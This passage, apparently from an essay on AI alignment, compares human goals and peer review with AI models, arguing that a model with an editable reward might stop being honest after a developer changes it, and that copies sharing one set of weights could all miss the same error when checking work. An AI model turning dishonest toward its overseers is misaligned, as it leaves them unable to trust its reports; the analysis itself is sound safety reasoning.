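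The same distinction applies to goals. Humans came to pursue goals other than genetic fitness, which would be better evidence about a model with drives of its own than about one whose reward the developer could easily rewrite. However, a model with an editable reward might not stay honest after a new developer changed that reward, whereas a bookkeeper usually stays honest when she changes jobs because her new employer has not altered what she cares about.

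Finally, when people check each other's work, they rely on having learned separately. If three accountants trained at different firms approve the same books, their agreement is some evidence that the books are correct. Three copies of a model that share one set of weights could all miss the same error, and after the next update every other copy would miss it too.
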